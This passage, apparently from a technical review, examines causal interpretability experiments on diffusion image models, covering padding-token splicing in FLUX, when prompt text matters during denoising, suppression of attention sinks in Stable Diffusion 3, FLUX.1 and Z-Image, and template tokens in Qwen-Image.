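In the pseudocode above, the kept vectors evolve inside the altered run. The splice overwrites the positions outside S and leaves the others to develop alongside the altered image. The alternative is to copy the kept vectors as well. This takes a third run, C, which processes the full prompt without any changes, and two more lines in the splice:

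```
for each position i in S:
    textA[i] = textC[i]
```

The paper describes a model that simultaneously processes a run with the full prompt and a run with clean pads, and a mixed representation that conditions the image. This description fits either version, but the choice of version changes what the pads-only image can show.

If the kept pads are updated in the altered run, they cannot read from the prompt tokens, because the splice overwrites the prompt positions before the first block and again before each later one. The only prompt content in the token vectors would be whatever T5 left in the pads during encoding. A prompt-like image would then be evidence about T5, not about whether the diffusion model writes content into the padding.

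If the padding tokens are taken from an unmodified run, then at each block they contain all the information they have picked up inside the diffusion model from the words and the developing image. If the resulting image resembles what the prompt describes, this shows that the padding tokens contained usable information and that the image tokens could access it.

The scores suggest copying. With evolving pads, in-process replacement would leave the altered run with less prompt content than encoder-output replacement does, because the prompt positions could not take on prompt content either. It would then be strange for the score to rise from near the clean baseline to 0.23. The paper also gives both the full and the clean representations a layer index, which fits a splice of vectors from two separate runs. This evidence is indirect, so it is worth checking the released code, linked from the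 project page, before reproducing the test.

Copied pads may also carry information that no word in the prompt specified. The untouched run starts from the same noise and produces the original image, so its pads can pick up that image's layout and background, and may pass them on when spliced into the altered run. Part of the 0.76 could reflect this information, which would explain why windows and furniture appear in the pads-only image.

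For the removal test, the better choice is the opposite one:

| Test | Kept vectors evolve | Kept vectors are copied |
|---|---|---|
| Pads only | Measures what the text encoder left in the pads | Measures what the pads have gathered by each block |
| Prompt tokens only | Measures the full loss from keeping the pads clean | Misses the influence that pads have through the prompt tokens |

In an untouched run, the pads can pass content to the prompt tokens, which pass it on to the image. Copied prompt tokens still carry that content, so replacing the pads in the last cell removes only what flows directly from the pads to the image. Mediation analysis makes the same distinction between a direct effect and a total effect. If Toker and colleagues copied the prompt tokens, the fall from 1.00 to 0.90 may understate how much FLUX depends on its padding.

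A new study would do best to let the kept vectors evolve in removal tests, copy them in keep-only tests, and report which version it used. For the pads, the keep-only test is worth running both ways, because the difference between the results shows how much content the pads gained during denoising.

### The pooled CLIP vector

The splice does not change CLIP's pooled vector (pA and pB in the pseudocode). This vector is easy to overlook because the FLUX transformer takes it as a separate input, called "pooled_projections" in code hosted on Hugging Face.

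*Padding Tone* doesn't specify which pooled vector the altered runs received. If the pads-only run kept the prompt's vector, some information about the subject could have reached the image without passing through any pad. The clean-pad control probably lacked this information, since the paper describes it as an ordinary run on a prompt full of padding. The difference between 0.23 and 0.10 would then include the effects of both the pads and the pooled vector.

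If the pads-only run used the pooled vector from the padding input, that vector carried no information about the prompt, and the pads account for the whole difference. But if the researchers did the same in the prompt-only run, that run lost the prompt's pooled vector as well as the pads, and losing the vector may have caused part of the fall to 0.90.

The leak through the pooled vector is probably small. Encoder-output replacement has the same leak, yet FLUX's pads-only images scored close to the clean baseline in that test. Unless the researchers treated the pooled vector differently in the two tests, it can't explain why the score is so much higher in this one. The pelican experiment by Kaplan and colleagues also suggests that the leak is small, since the pieces "pe" and "an" failed to produce the bird even though the pooled vector was available.

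One more image per prompt and seed, made with clean pads at every position and the pooled vector from the prompt, would settle how much the pooled vector does alone. If the image's similarity to the prompt is about 0.10, the pooled vector alone does almost nothing. If it is close to 0.23, most of the evidence that FLUX's padding holds prompt content disappears.

### Padding as registers

Toker and colleagues suggest that FLUX uses its pads as registers, positions where a network stores information and reads it back later. The idea comes from other transformers. Darcet and colleagues added registers to vision transformers, and Burtsev and colleagues added memory tokens to language models. Both are extra positions that don't stand for any part of the input. Pads would suit this role because FLUX has hundreds of them and they enter the diffusion model with almost no content.

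A register has to receive content, hold it over several blocks and pass it on to something that uses it. If the vectors came from an untouched run, the pads-only result partly supports the first and last requirements, because content got into the pads and the image tokens could read it. The test doesn't show that the pads hold content, because the splice supplied fresh vectors before each block. A pad that only mirrored the current state of the image would give the same result.

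FLUX seems to have little need for this storage, since removing the pads causes only a small loss. The words and the image tokens can hold most of the same information. A more direct test of storage would clean the pads only before one block in the middle of the network. If the image then loses a detail that earlier blocks had written into the pads, the later blocks were relying on the pads to store it.

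Storage of this kind could in any case last only for one denoising step, because each step begins again with the text encoder's output.

This restart also makes it easy to limit a replacement to certain steps. When the experimenter stops overwriting a position, the next step begins with that position's original vector, and only the image still carries the effect of the replacement. Limiting a replacement to certain blocks is harder to do cleanly, because the position can start taking in information again as soon as the replacement stops.

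### Replacing tokens in early or late steps

A token that matters for the image as a whole may do its work in a few steps. To find out when, one replaces it only during a chosen set of steps T and measures

R(S, T) = E[Y(all) − Y(S replaced during T)]

The effects for early and late steps don't necessarily add up to the effect for the whole run. If a token's early influence has already determined the subject, its late influence may be redundant, just as two tokens can be redundant with each other.

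Two studies from 2024 tested when text affects the image during generation in Stable Diffusion. They used an earlier generation of models, with cross-attention and 50-step runs, but their experimental designs still work.

Yi and colleagues started from an observation about how images form. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cross-attention maps already showed the outline of the final object after about ten of 50 steps, while texture came later. They explained this with the frequencies that make up an image. Low frequencies correspond to large shapes and high frequencies to fine detail. A noisy latent is

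xₜ = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

where ᾱ rises from near 0 to near 1 during denoising. Yi and colleagues showed that for a latent of M × N positions, the noise has about the same power, 1/(MN), at every frequency. The image therefore stands out from the noise at frequency (u, v) once

ᾱ |F(u, v)|² > (1 − ᾱ) / (MN)

where F(u, v) is the image's own strength at that frequency. Images are much stronger at low frequencies, so large shapes pass this threshold while ᾱ is still small, and fine detail has to wait.

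If shape comes first, the tokens that determine shape should have most of their effect early. Yi and colleagues had already found that the closing tokens, meaning the EOS and the identical tokens that pad the prompt, mostly determine the object. For the first part of the run, they combined the words of one prompt with the closing tokens of another, then restored the original closing tokens. The images still matched the prompt that had supplied the substituted tokens. The match weakened only slightly as the researchers shortened this period, until it covered just the first few steps.

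They rescaled each score so that its worst value became 0 and its best became 1. The curves therefore show when the influence of the closing tokens drops, but not how large that influence is.

A second experiment removed the whole text from part of the run. Stable Diffusion normally makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

ε = ε(no text) + w[ε(text) − ε(no text)]

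Yi and colleagues used a guidance scale w of 7.5. Setting w to 0 leaves only the prediction without text. They did this at the start of the run and switched the text on later. As they extended the period without text over the first 20 steps, the similarity to the ordinary image dropped quickly. Using text in the remaining 30 steps did not restore it.

They also tried the reverse, with text at the start and none at the end, on 30,000 captions from COCO. The table gives the CLIP score between image and caption, multiplied by 100:

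| Final steps without text, out of 50 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| 30 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

For the two Stable Diffusion models, using the text in only the first 20 steps works nearly as well as using it in all 50. Dropping it from the last 30 steps also saved about 27% of the computing time, because the model no longer made the prediction with text in those steps. Together with the previous experiment, this is strong evidence that early text is enough for a good match and that late text can't replace it.

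PixArt-α, by contrast, loses almost a third of its score when the last 30 steps have no text. The sampler seems to be part of the reason. With a different sampler, DPM-Solver, and 25 steps, removing the text from the last 15 steps (the same share of the run) lowered PixArt-α's score only from 30.7 to 29.4. Whether text matters only in the early steps therefore appears to depend on both the model and the sampler.

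Yi and colleagues explain the decline of the text's influence through the direction in which each step moves the latent. By Bayes' rule, this direction has two parts:

∇ log p(x | text) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(text | x)

The first part makes the latent look more like an image, and the second makes it fit the text better. Once the rough shapes fit the prompt, there is less to correct, so the second part should shrink. The guidance term w[ε(text) − ε(no text)], which stands in for the second part, shrank over the run. But a small correction can still matter for a small detail. A CLIP score averaged over thousands of captions would hardly change if a bird's colour changed slightly in the last ten steps.

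### Switching prompts partway through

Replacing a token with a blank shows at which steps removing it harms the image. To find the steps where a token's presence causes harm, researchers can switch between two complete prompts during generation. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Fair Queue* to find out why some prompts produced broken images.

The prompts came from ITI-GEN, a method for making a model show different groups of people equally often. ITI-GEN appends three learned tokens to a base prompt such as "A headshot of a person". It trains them on reference photographs, so that one set stands for smiling people and another for people who aren't smiling. Some of the resulting images contained a dog, several distorted faces or a vague cartoon. Teo and colleagues suspected that the learned tokens had absorbed irrelevant differences between the photographs, such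 as pose and accessories.

For comparison they used ordinary prompts such as "A headshot of a person smiling", which gave the intended expression in about 98% of images. They then switched between the two kinds of prompt during the run, starting from the same noise:

| First steps | Remaining steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | Ordinary prompt | The early structure is faulty and the final image stays disrupted |
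| Ordinary prompt | Learned tokens | The face forms properly and the learned tokens add the attribute |

Switching partway through a run shows that the same learned tokens are harmful at the start and useful later, whereas comparing complete runs would have shown only that they spoil some images. It also shows that text still has an effect after the main shapes are in place, since a smile can appear on a face that has already formed. This doesn't contradict the results of Yi and colleagues, who removed late text that agreed with the early text, because here the late prompt adds something new.

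The attention maps from the early steps point to a possible mechanism. The maps for the learned tokens were scattered or covered irrelevant areas, and words such as "of" and "a" received more attention than usual. The vectors for "of" and "a" are identical in both prompts, because the prompts begin with the same words and CLIP encodes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The extra attention must therefore come from lower scores for other tokens in the softmax or from changes in the image, so it is better evidence of a disturbance than of anything these words contribute.

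Teo and colleagues turned the result into a method, *FairQueue*, which uses the base prompt for the first 20% of the steps and the learned prompt for the rest. It also scales up the attention to the learned tokens to compensate for their absence from the early steps. The table compares FairQueue with using the learned prompt throughout. The first measure is the departure from equal representation, and the second is the perceptual distance from the image generated with the base prompt alone. Lower is better for both.

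| Attribute | Imbalance, learned prompt throughout | Imbalance, *FairQueue* | Distance, learned prompt throughout | Distance, *FairQueue* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.557 | 0.284 |
| High cheekbones | 0.318 | 0.005 | 0.538 | 0.330 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.486 | 0.391 |

The distance falls for all three attributes, as expected if the first ten of 50 steps fix the composition, because both images have the same prompt and noise during those steps. The imbalance results are less consistent, and they also depend on the stronger attention, so they don't isolate the effect of the switch.

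Teo and colleagues compared switching at 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the run for the smiling attribute to choose the switching point. Image quality was best at 20%, and switching later made the imbalance much worse. Evidently, the learned tokens must be introduced before the face is too fully formed for its expression to change.

A switch at 20% is impossible in a model that makes an image in four steps, such as FLUX.1-schnell, because the first step is 25% of the run. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing models, since samplers remove different amounts of noise per step. Anyone repeating these experiments on a newer model would do better to define early and late by the amount of noise left in the latent.

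## Removing the tokens that receive the most attention

Two studies from 2026 tested whether attention weights measure a token's importance by suppressing the tokens that received the most attention while the image formed. If the weights measured importance, blocking these tokens should do more damage than blocking any others. In Stable Diffusion 3, the pictures changed considerably but matched their prompts about as well as before. This is good evidence that a token can receive a lot of attention without being necessary for the prompt's meaning, although most of the tests altered only a few layers or heads.

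### Finding the most-attended tokens

A token's attention mass is the average weight it receives from all positions:

mⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where N is the number of positions in the sequence. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, compute this separately for every head at every denoising step, because the top token can change from one step to the next. They call the k tokens with the highest mass the sinks of that head.

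In Stable Diffusion 3, the top token received 1.9% of the attention in layer 6, 9.5% in layer 12 and 5.1% in layer 18. An even split over the model's more than 4,000 positions would give each token about 0.02%, so the top token in layer 12 received roughly 400 times that amount. The top token's share was highest in the early steps and then fell, while the combined share of the top five tokens rose from 31% to 42%.

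The definition favours text tokens, as Wu and Summa acknowledge. Image tokens make up more than nine-tenths of the sequence, so the average mostly reflects attention from image positions. A token that only other text tokens attend to would rarely rank highest.

### Lowering the score or replacing the value

There are two ways to suppress a token inside an attention layer. Suppose the token has weight w and value vector v at some position, and let r be the sum of the other tokens' contributions. The ordinary output is wv + r.

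On the score path, the experimenter subtracts a large number from the token's score before the softmax. The token's weight drops to almost zero, and the softmax divides the freed weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The output becomes r / (1 − w). A milder version adds log η to the score, which multiplies the token's weight by η before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one.

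On the value path, the experimenter keeps the weights unchanged and replaces v, for example with zeros or with the average of the other value vectors. With zeros, the output becomes r.

Both routes remove the token's own contribution, but they can have very different effects. In the invented head from the section on attention maps, the start token had a weight of 0.70 and a short value vector:

| Intervention on the start token | Output | Length of the change |
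|---|---|---|
| None | (1.01, 0.28) | 0 |
| Weight lowered to zero | (2.67, 0) | 1.68 |
| Value vector set to zero | (0.80, 0) | 0.35 |
| Value vector set to the average of the other two | (2.20, −1.05) | 1.78 |

Lowering the sink's weight affects the picture mostly by increasing the weights of "pelican" and "lake", so any change in the picture may be unrelated to the sink's content.

Neither route directly changes the token's representation. The token still takes in information from other tokens, and unmodified layers can still read from it. This makes the intervention much weaker than in-process replacement, which empties a position before every block. Suppressing a sink in layer 12 shows only whether the model depends on that token in that layer.

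### The match with the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3

For their main experiment, Wu and Summa used the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. They used the same seed and 20 steps to generate each image with and without suppression. To suppress a token, they subtracted 10,000 from its score, which reduced the top token's mass in layer 12 from 9.5% to less than 0.001%.

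The CLIP score measured how well the images matched the prompt, and LPIPS measured how much their appearance changed. The evaluation also used HPS-v2, a model that predicts which images people will prefer.

| Suppressed in each head | Change in CLIP score (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
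| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

A second table in the paper shows the CLIP changes in the first and last rows with the opposite sign, but these changes are tiny with either sign.

Wu and Summa treat any CLIP change below 0.002 as too small to matter. The interval for the single top token lies entirely within that margin, so the experiment was precise enough to rule out a meaningful change in the average score.

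CLIP scores may not reflect the kind of damage that suppression causes, so they also scored the images with BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about a picture. The BLIP-2 score changed by +0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to +0.0040. On 5,000 COCO captions, suppressing the top token in layer 12 left the CLIP score the same to three decimal places and again gave an LPIPS of 0.189.

When Wu and Summa added their attention code but left the suppression off, all 100 images were pixel-for-pixel identical to the originals, so the added code does not cause the change in appearance.

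### How much the picture changes

To find out whether blocking any token would change the picture this much, Wu and Summa compared the effects of blocking sinks and blocking random tokens. They used 64 prompts and chose the sinks differently this time, averaging the attention mass over all heads in layer 12. They then blocked the same top tokens in every head.

| Number of tokens blocked | LPIPS, most-attended tokens | LPIPS, random tokens |
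|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

Blocking one sink changed the picture more than six times as much as blocking one random token. In the example images, the layout, viewpoint and style often changed, but the subject stayed recognizable. Blocking a random token left the picture close to the original.

The CLIP change of −0.0005 came with an LPIPS of 0.189, and the 0.347 comes from a different experiment. In the 64-prompt test, blocking one sink changed the CLIP score by −0.001, with a wider interval from −0.003 to +0.002.

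The gap between 0.189 and 0.347 suggests that the amount of attention removed is a poor guide to the size of the effect, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. When every head blocks its own top token, the layer loses at least as much attention as when all heads block the same one, because each head loses its largest weight. Yet the picture changed less, perhaps because a token blocked in one head remained available to others, whereas the shared block made its token unavailable to the whole layer.

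If Wu and Summa drew the random control tokens from the whole sequence, more than nine in ten were image tokens, while nearly all the sinks were text tokens. In a separate test, blocking text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, and blocking image sinks gave only 0.037. Part of the sixfold difference may therefore come from comparing text tokens with image tokens. Random text tokens, including pads, would be a fairer control.

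It is also unclear what kind of change this is. Wu and Summa argue that suppression moves each image to another of the model's normal outputs. Their own evidence for this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which, like KID, measures how much two sets of images differ as a whole:

| Difference between the two sets | FID |
|---|---|
| New seeds | 115 |
| Different sampler | 331 |
| Top token suppressed, layer 12 | 432 |
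| Top token suppressed, layers 6, 12 and 18 | 992 |
| Top five tokens suppressed, layer 12 | 996 |

Even the mildest version of suppression gives an FID almost four times the value for new seeds, which suggests that many of the images shift in the same way, perhaps in colour or style. If suppression only produced another normal image for the same prompt, the two values should be close. The seed comparison used 100 images and the suppression tests used 553. Smaller sets tend to give higher FIDs, so the gap would probably be wider with sets of equal size.

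The size of the change also depends on the guidance scale. LPIPS was 0.07 at a scale of 3, 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12, as expected, because a higher scale amplifies any change that suppression makes to the prediction with text. The number of steps mattered less, with an LPIPS of 0.15 for eight steps and 0.22 for 50.

### Blocking more tokens and choosing the steps

With more tokens blocked, the preference score starts to fall. The table gives the loss in HPS-v2 from blocking sinks beyond the loss from blocking the same number of random tokens:

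| Number of tokens blocked | Extra change in HPS-v2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 (−0.005 to +0.002) |
| 10 | −0.005 (−0.008 to −0.001) |
| 50 | −0.020 (−0.026 to −0.013) |

The image models FLUX.1 and Z-Image score just under 0.30 on HPS-v2. A loss of 0.020 from that level would be about 7%, enough to suggest that the pictures became visibly worse.

Wu and Summa report that the CLIP score remained stable when they removed up to 50 tokens, but these tests again used only 64 prompts. At 50 tokens, the interval runs from −0.008 to +0.004, which includes zero but also losses four times as large as the margin they set for a meaningful change. The evidence that alignment is unchanged is therefore strong for one token but much weaker for 50.

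They also limited suppression to part of the run, using 32 prompts:

| Suppression during | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No steps | 0.3288 |
| First fifth of the run | 0.3294 |
| Middle fifth | 0.3286 |
| Last fifth | 0.3290 |
| All steps | 0.3281 |

Suppressing sinks in the early steps did not lower the score, even though sinks are strongest then. With so few prompts, the differences between these scores mean little. LPIPS for each part of the run would have been more useful, since it could show when the layout and style change. The earlier experiments on timing suggest that early suppression would cause most of this change.

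Another series of tests lowered the score in stages or replaced the value vector with zeros or an average. The results barely changed, but these tests appear to have targeted the token at position 0 instead of the sinks, and the two overlapped in less than 0.2% of cases. So the evidence about real sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 comes almost entirely from the score path.

In SDXL, Wu and Summa suppressed the token that received the most attention in the middle block of the U-Net for 100 prompts. Suppressing it in cross-attention changed the CLIP score by −0.0003 (interval −0.0019 to +0.0012), with an LPIPS of 0.077. Suppressing it in self-attention, where image positions attend to one another, changed the CLIP score by +0.0004, with an LPIPS of 0.045.

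If the token that received the most attention was the start token, as it is in earlier Stable Diffusion models, the cross-attention result would be unsurprising, because the start token contains no information from the prompt.

### Which tokens are the sinks

All but one of 48,000 sinks that Wu and Summa recorded in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens. They did not identify which text tokens these were, though the interpretation of the result depends heavily on it. If removing a word did not reduce alignment, that would mean other tokens can stand in for it, but the same result for an empty padding token would be almost no evidence of this.

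Judging by their position data, pads may well be among the sinks. The top sinks lay between positions of about 4,016 and 4,231, mostly in the early part of the text. Since 4,096 image tokens come before the text, the upper end of this range is around the 136th text position, and GenEval prompts are far shorter than that.

This ordering also weakens one of the paper's claims. Wu and Summa found that the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 almost never fell on position 0, and they contrast this with language models, where sinks are usually on the first token. But position 0 in this model is an image patch. CLIP's start token would be at about position 4,096, well inside the range where the sinks occurred, so the sinks could have been on that token.

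Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, looked at where sinks occur in FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image. The table shows how often a position was the most-attended one, or among the top five, across the attention heads:

| Model and position | What is there | Top token | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, 7 | Early text | 12.95% | 32.26% |
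| FLUX.1, 511 | Last text position | 6.05% | 23.06% |
| FLUX.1, 4544 | Bottom-left corner of the image | 3.04% | 18.33% |
| Z-Image, 4096 | First text position | 10.89% | 21.31% |
| Z-Image, 4109 | Early text | 11.62% | 32.49% |

FLUX.1 puts its 512 text positions before the image, so position 511 is the last text position. When a prompt is shorter than 512 tokens, that position holds a padding token, which describes nothing but is still among the five most-attended tokens in almost a quarter of the heads. Li and colleagues describe it as a boundary between text and image, which may be why it attracts attention.

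Position 7 is harder to interpret because it can hold a word, the end marker or a pad, depending on the length of the prompt. In FLUX.1, only 6.8% of heads had a top position that varied strongly from prompt to prompt on GenEval's short prompts, compared with 92.2% on DPG-Bench's longer, denser prompts. This would fit sinks that move with the end of the prompt, although Li and colleagues point out that the two collections also differ in content and complexity.

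Largely the same heads produce sinks for both sets of prompts. Their pattern across the network correlated at more than 0.98 between the two sets, and only 3 to 5% of heads in each model were strongly concentrated on one token. A heat map from such a head may therefore reflect the network's usual behavior more than the prompt.

The models also differ in how many of their top sinks are at image positions. In FLUX.1, the share rose from 41% early in denoising to 50% late, and in Z-Image from 7% to 13%. Nearly all the top sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 are text tokens, but this is not a general property of joint attention.

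### Suppressing sinks in FLUX.1 and Z-Image

Li and colleagues tried three interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. They lowered the sinks' attention scores by 10 (which divides the sinks' weights by about 22,000 before rescaling), set the sinks' value vectors to zero, or removed the heads. The table gives the average percentage change over four measures. GenEval and DPG-Bench measure how well the images match the prompt, and HPS-v2 and a similar model, ImageReward, predict human preference.

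| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Sink scores lowered | −0.19% | −0.36% |
| Sink values set to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Heads removed | −4.19% | −2.36% |

The small losses from lowering the scores agree with the results for Stable Diffusion 3. Li and colleagues interpret the larger losses from setting the values to zero as a sign that the sinks' value vectors carry useful information. The comparison can't show this, because both interventions remove the sink's contribution almost completely. They differ in the rest of the output, which is r / (1 − w) when the scores are lowered and r when the values are set to zero. Setting the values to zero therefore shrinks the output of a head that gives most of its attention to a sink, and this alone might explain the extra loss. The differences are also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

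Another test blocked the three common sink positions in FLUX.1 (7, 511 and 4544) during all or half of the run:

| Positions blocked during | GenEval | DPG-Bench | HPS-v2 | ImageReward | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 67.14 | 83.67 | 29.62 | 0.9539 | |
| All steps | 64.81 | 84.19 | 29.46 | 0.9638 | −0.59% |
| First half | 65.45 | 83.74 | 29.59 | 0.9631 | −0.39% |
| Second half | 64.95 | 83.77 | 29.48 | 0.9617 | −0.70% |

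GenEval fell by 2.3 points, but the average does not show this because DPG-Bench and ImageReward went up. GenEval uses object detectors to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. Wu and Summa used its prompts but not its scoring, so they could have missed a loss of this kind.

All three versions lowered the GenEval score, which is a reason to doubt that sinks never matter for composition but doesn't establish that they do. The versions share a single baseline, and there was no test with random positions. In some prompts, position 7 can also fall on an object word, so the test blocks part of the request.

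Tests on Infinity-2B show that these measures can detect a token the model needs. Infinity-2B builds an image from coarse to fine instead of denoising it, starting from a single token that represents the whole picture. That token is also its main attention sink. Blocking it from the start lowered the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, while blocking it from the fourth scale onwards lowered the score only to 62.90. The effects in FLUX.1 are slight by comparison.

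Li and colleagues also trained one extra token for FLUX.1, tied to no word or patch, to see whether it would replace the existing sinks. GenEval rose from 67.14 to 68.85. But the new token became the top sink in only 0.53% of heads, and position 7 lost only half a percentage point, so a shift of sinks probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

### Removing whole heads

Removing a head does more damage than suppressing its sink, but it also removes everything else the head does. For Z-Image, Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with the strongest sinks with other heads:

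| Heads removed | GenEval | Average change over four measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | |
| 50 with the strongest sinks | 72.94 | −2.36% |
| 50 at random | 74.02 | −1.84% |
| 50 with the weakest sinks | 74.32 | −1.60% |

Removing random heads causes more than three-quarters of the average loss, so most of the damage comes from losing any 50 heads. The remaining difference suggests that heads with sinks contribute somewhat more to the image than others, perhaps through the attention they give to other tokens.

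The result was the opposite in Mochi, a video model. In *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed all of Mochi's sink heads, about 4% of its heads, without reducing video quality. Removing the same number of random heads did reduce quality. They also found that Mochi's sinks have unusually short value vectors, which would explain why those heads contribute so little.

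This comparison uses only one example prompt and doesn't control for depth. Mochi's sink heads are all in its last four layers, so few later layers depend on their output, whereas the random heads can be in any layer. In Z-Image, the strongest sink head is near the beginning of the network. A better control would remove random heads from the same layers as the sink heads.

A model can also learn to work without strong sinks. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image models from scratch with and without a learned gate that scales the attention output and suppresses sinks. Their GenEval scores were nearly the same, at 0.7862 with the gate and 0.7861 without it. On ordinary user prompts from DPG-Bench, the model with the gate scored higher, at 59.0 against 55.5. The suppression tests can't show whether a model can learn to work without sinks, because they remove a token from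 a finished model that had learned to use it.

### Not needed for alignment, but not without effect

In the terms of the first section, suppressing the top token in Stable Diffusion 3 has an effect close to zero if Y is the CLIP score, but clearly larger than zero if Y is the appearance of the image. Removing these tokens can therefore have consequences even when the score doesn't change. For example, someone who edits a picture and wants the background to stay the same would notice the difference immediately.

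The unchanged score has several possible explanations. The sink may hold nothing from the prompt, in which case suppressing it changes the picture only by changing the weights of other tokens. It may hold content that other tokens, or the same token in other layers, also supply. Or it may affect details that the prompt doesn't mention, as the pads in FLUX seem to do. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan and colleagues (2026) similarly report that disrupting extremely large values inside Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX gave images that lacked fine detail.

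Keeping only the sinks could help separate these explanations, because an empty sink would produce nothing recognizable by itself. Wen and colleagues tried this on Mochi, which directs most of its attention to text to the prompt's start token. They removed the features of every later text token and still got a very similar video of a flower opening in a meadow at sunrise. Mochi's text encoder lets tokens draw on the tokens both before and after them, so its start token can take in the whole prompt, unlike CLIP's. The result covers only one prompt, but it proves that a special token that receives a lot of attention isn't always empty.

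## Tracing content as it moves between tokens

A token that carries almost no content when it leaves the text encoder can gain content inside a joint-attention model, so its starting vector doesn't show what it contributes later. Researchers have to trace the prompt's content from layer to layer to find where it ends up. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li and colleagues did this for Qwen-Image's template tokens, which mark the chat format. They conclude that information about the object named in the prompt passes from the prompt tokens to the image tokens and then to the template tokens, which keep it available to later layers.

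Experiments on other models confirm that image tokens pass object content to text tokens. The evidence that Qwen-Image relies on its template tokens to store the object is weaker, because the main experiments either copy image content as well or may damage the template tokens' vectors.

### Attention to the template tokens

Five template tokens follow the prompt in Qwen-Image: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. In the first test, Li and colleagues measured the attention mass these tokens receive from image positions, averaged over layers, heads and denoising steps.

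For the prompt "An apple", the template tokens received 23% of the image's attention and the two prompt tokens received 2%. The next table shows results for three collections of longer prompts. The third column counts only the attention that image positions give to text.

| Prompts | Prompt tokens, on average | Share of attention to text that goes to template tokens | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
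|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

On GenEval, text receives only about 24% of the image's attention, and the rest goes to other image positions. The template tokens therefore receive 19% of the total, not 76%.

The share also depends on the length of the prompt, so the ratio per token is the more stable result. If each template token receives r times as much attention as a prompt token, the five template tokens together receive about 5r / (5r + n) of the attention for a prompt of n tokens. With the ratios in the table, their share falls below half once the prompt is longer than about 31 to 36 tokens.

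### What the template tokens contain at the start

Qwen-Image's text encoder lets the template tokens take in information from the prompt before them, so they could already contain information about the object when they enter the diffusion model. To test this, Li and colleagues swapped the template tokens between prompts, as described in the first section. The images kept the object from the prompt tokens, and only minor details that the prompt didn't specify changed. The same kind of swap had the opposite result in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the closing tokens mostly determined the object.

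They then averaged the template vectors of 100 GenEval prompts and replaced the template vectors of 40 other prompts with this average. The replacement changed the vectors by 36% of their length but the model's first denoising prediction by only 1.8%. The similarity between the original and altered images had a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93, measured with DINOv3, a vision model that converts images into feature vectors.

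The mean similarity (0.93) is lower than the median (0.99) because a minority of images changed a lot, so the less similar half must average only about 0.87. Most of the images below 0.90 still showed the right object, but a few had the wrong object, number or attributes.

In some of these failures, the model produced a portrait of a person, as it does from an empty prompt. Removing the words "a photo of" from the prompts before averaging didn't change this. Stronger guidance largely restored the intended object. Li and colleagues conclude that the template tokens carry a little of the prompt's meaning, and that this matters only when the rest of the signal is weak.

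This is good evidence that Qwen-Image usually doesn't need the prompt-specific part of these vectors. The model may still need the tokens themselves, since an average template token still has everything template tokens have in common. The test also leaves the prompt tokens in place, so it can't reveal content that both groups of tokens hold.

### Copying attention heads between two runs

In the third test, Li and colleagues changed values inside the diffusion model. They ran one generation for "An apple" and another for "A banana", then replaced the query, key and value vectors of attention heads in the apple run with those from the banana run. They used Qwen-Image-2512, an updated release of Qwen-Image, with an add-on from the Wuli team that lets it generate images in two steps, but ran only one step.

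The model has 1,440 heads, and the order of copying made a large difference:

- When they started with the heads in which the image attends most to the prompt tokens, the apple didn't become a banana. The image moved towards the portrait that the model generates without a prompt.
- When they started with the heads in which the image attends least to the prompt tokens, about 18% of the heads were enough to produce a banana.

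Li and colleagues take this as a first sign that the object's identity is in the template tokens and that the heads that read the prompt have little causal role.

The result supports a weaker conclusion. A head that pays little attention to the prompt may attend mostly to the image rather than to the template tokens. The copied vectors also include those at the image positions, which hold banana content as soon as the prompt has influenced them, so the transplant may work by copying part of a banana image into the apple run.

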